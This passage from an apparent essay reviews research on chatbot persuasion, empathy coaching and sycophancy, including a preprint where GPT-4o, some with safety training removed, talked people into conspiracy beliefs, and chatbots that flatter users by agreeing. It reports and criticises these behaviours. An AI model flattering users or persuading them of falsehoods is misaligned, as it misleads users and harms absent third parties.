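Later studies have repeated the basic result but disagree about the effect of knowing that the other party is an AI. Gallegos and colleagues cite an experiment by Boissin and others (2025) in which the dialogues worked about equally well whether the other party was labeled an AI or a person. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of 554 people by Ballot and others, in which an AI reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a person. In both studies, an AI that disagreed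 with participants changed minds whether or not they thought it was human.

It is harder to tell whether participants had reflected. They might have weighed the evidence or deferred to a fluent opponent that knew more than they did. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a January 2026 preprint by Costello, Pelrine and others, provides some evidence for deference. Its 2,724 participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version of the model with its safety training removed raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. If people had been distinguishing good arguments from bad ones, the false side should have been less persuasive.

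The false side did much worse when the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate information, so the benefit came largely from the quality of what the chatbot told people. This is consistent with Gallegos and colleagues' view that AI persuades mainly through facts. It also makes the conspiracy dialogues a limited guide to quarrels. GPT-4 Turbo had more information about the moon landing than its users did, but a user who has quarrelled with a sister has more information about her than the chatbot. A chatbot that argues back just as confidently in that case may talk someone out of a justified grievance.

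### Practising on an AI

A chatbot can also give users someone to practice empathy with, instead of offering them empathy. Landes and Everett defend this use in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*. They regard an AI's own empathy as fake but argue that any empathy people develop with its help would be real, just as five dollars is worth the same however it was obtained. They doubt that casual use would help, because moral growth takes directed effort and people tend to put less effort into talking with a chatbot. They recommend building AI into training methods that already work, such as role play.

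Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, tested such a method with 968 people. Each participant had three four-minute conversations with an AI playing someone in trouble, such as someone who had lost a job or had a relative with cancer. After the first and second conversations, some participants got written feedback from an AI coach on what they had just said, some watched two short videos by a human coach, and some got both. A control group got neither.

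A language model scored participants' messages on six behaviours, which the researchers combined as

score = (encouraging the person to say more + validating feelings + showing understanding) − (unsolicited advice + talking about oneself + dismissing feelings).

Compared with no coaching, the videos raised the score by 0.55 standard deviations, the AI coach by 0.98, and the two together by 1.26. Of the people with the AI coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of the control group. The coach's largest effects were to get people to ask more questions and give less unsolicited advice.

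Participants had little idea how well they were doing. While 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", the model rated 9% as having done so effectively. People who rated themselves higher did not score noticeably higher, and those who described themselves as naturally empathic did no better than others. Feedback is useful here, as it was in helping people reject planted mistakes, because people couldn't see the problem for themselves.

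The coach didn't make participants sound like chatbots. They copied a whole suggested phrase in only 1.3% of conversations, and they didn't use the template typical of AI empathy more often with practice. However, people who had both kinds of coaching sounded slightly more alike by the third conversation.

However, the coach taught the behaviours that the scoring model rewarded, so some improvement was to be expected. To check whether the scores matched people's preferences, the researchers asked 150 other people to compare pairs of conversations, and they tended to prefer the higher-scoring one. The paper reports that the coach's average gain of 2.9 points would lead an observer to prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time. But its statistical model predicts 51% for a gap of one point and 65% for five, which puts a 2.9-point gap at about 58%, so observers would notice the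 improvement but not reliably.

The trial measured what people wrote to a simulated stranger minutes after training. It didn't test whether they later listened better to people they knew, or could do so during an argument. The speakers had also done nothing wrong in the troubles they described, so the trial didn't test whether participants could validate a feeling without endorsing a bad plan. Someone who learned only the first three behaviours might become as agreeable as the chatbot. A closer test for the wedding dilemma would have the AI play the sister.

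### When people want comfort

A chatbot can most easily be warm without agreeing when a user's message contains both a feeling and a judgement. "That must have hurt" responds to the feeling without taking a position on the judgement. This is harder when the user treats agreement as proof of care, as in "You're on my side, aren't you?" Any honest answer short of yes may then sound cold, whatever its tone. In the experiments that held tone constant, agreement alone made people feel more understood, so a warm reply that disagrees will usually seem less empathetic than one that agrees.

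Asking questions may avoid part of this problem. Observers judged that the people Kumar and colleagues coached became better at making someone feel heard while giving less advice. A chatbot that asks what happened after the birthday shows interest without taking a side, and the user may reply that the sister rang to apologize.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' over-reliance on companion chatbots, recommends that chatbots be warm but truthful about not being human, let conversations end naturally, and never express jealousy or distress when the user leaves. Users who can leave without guilt are freer to talk to somebody else.

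Challenge is more likely to drive people away when it is constant or makes them feel they are failing. In the 2-4-6 puzzle, random triples helped people most but also led to far more drop-outs than triples that confirmed their guesses. The conspiracy believers in Costello and colleagues' study stayed for three rounds of disagreement, but they were paid to take part. In the 2026 experiment, participants liked the AI better when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it. A company that makes its chatbot more challenging may therefore lose users to a more flattering rival, and the better design won't help those who leave.

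Such designs also raise a moral objection. An adult who writes to a chatbot after a death in the family may want only comfort. Answering with counterarguments, or a reminder that nobody is listening, would be unkind and presumptuous. Kumar and colleagues' own scoring deducts points for unsolicited advice, even when it is sincere, and unsolicited scrutiny is hardly better. People don't expect a friend to question them every time they complain, and adults are entitled to decide what they want from a conversation.

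Landes and Everett argue that if comfort becomes something people buy from a technology company, empathy turns into a commodity instead of a way of connecting with others. They also worry that people who get used to a listener that never judges might lose patience with other people, who are messier and ask for something in return. They present this as a possibility, and the small difference in social satisfaction in the three-week study is only weak evidence for it.

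The objection is convincing when users want comfort, but much less so when they want a judgement. Someone who asks "That's fair, isn't it?" is asking for a judgement and often takes the reply as impartial, as many participants did with chatbots that agreed with them. Automatic agreement doesn't respect that person's choice, because they didn't choose to be flattered. The sister also has a stake in the answer but isn't part of the conversation.

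California's law partly follows this reasoning by restricting flattery for children but not for adults. However, operators must either establish each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. Adults may therefore have to prove their age or accept the limits meant for children. For those using a browser, proving their age could involve a face scan or an identity document.

A chatbot could also ask at the start whether the user wants to talk about how the birthday felt or work out whether to go to the wedding. People don't always want in the moment what they said they wanted in advance. Participants in one study said they wanted less validation from an AI than from people close to them, yet more than half of those in another preferred to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. Asking early would at least let users choose before the flattery begins, and those who chose comfort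 would know they hadn't received a second opinion.
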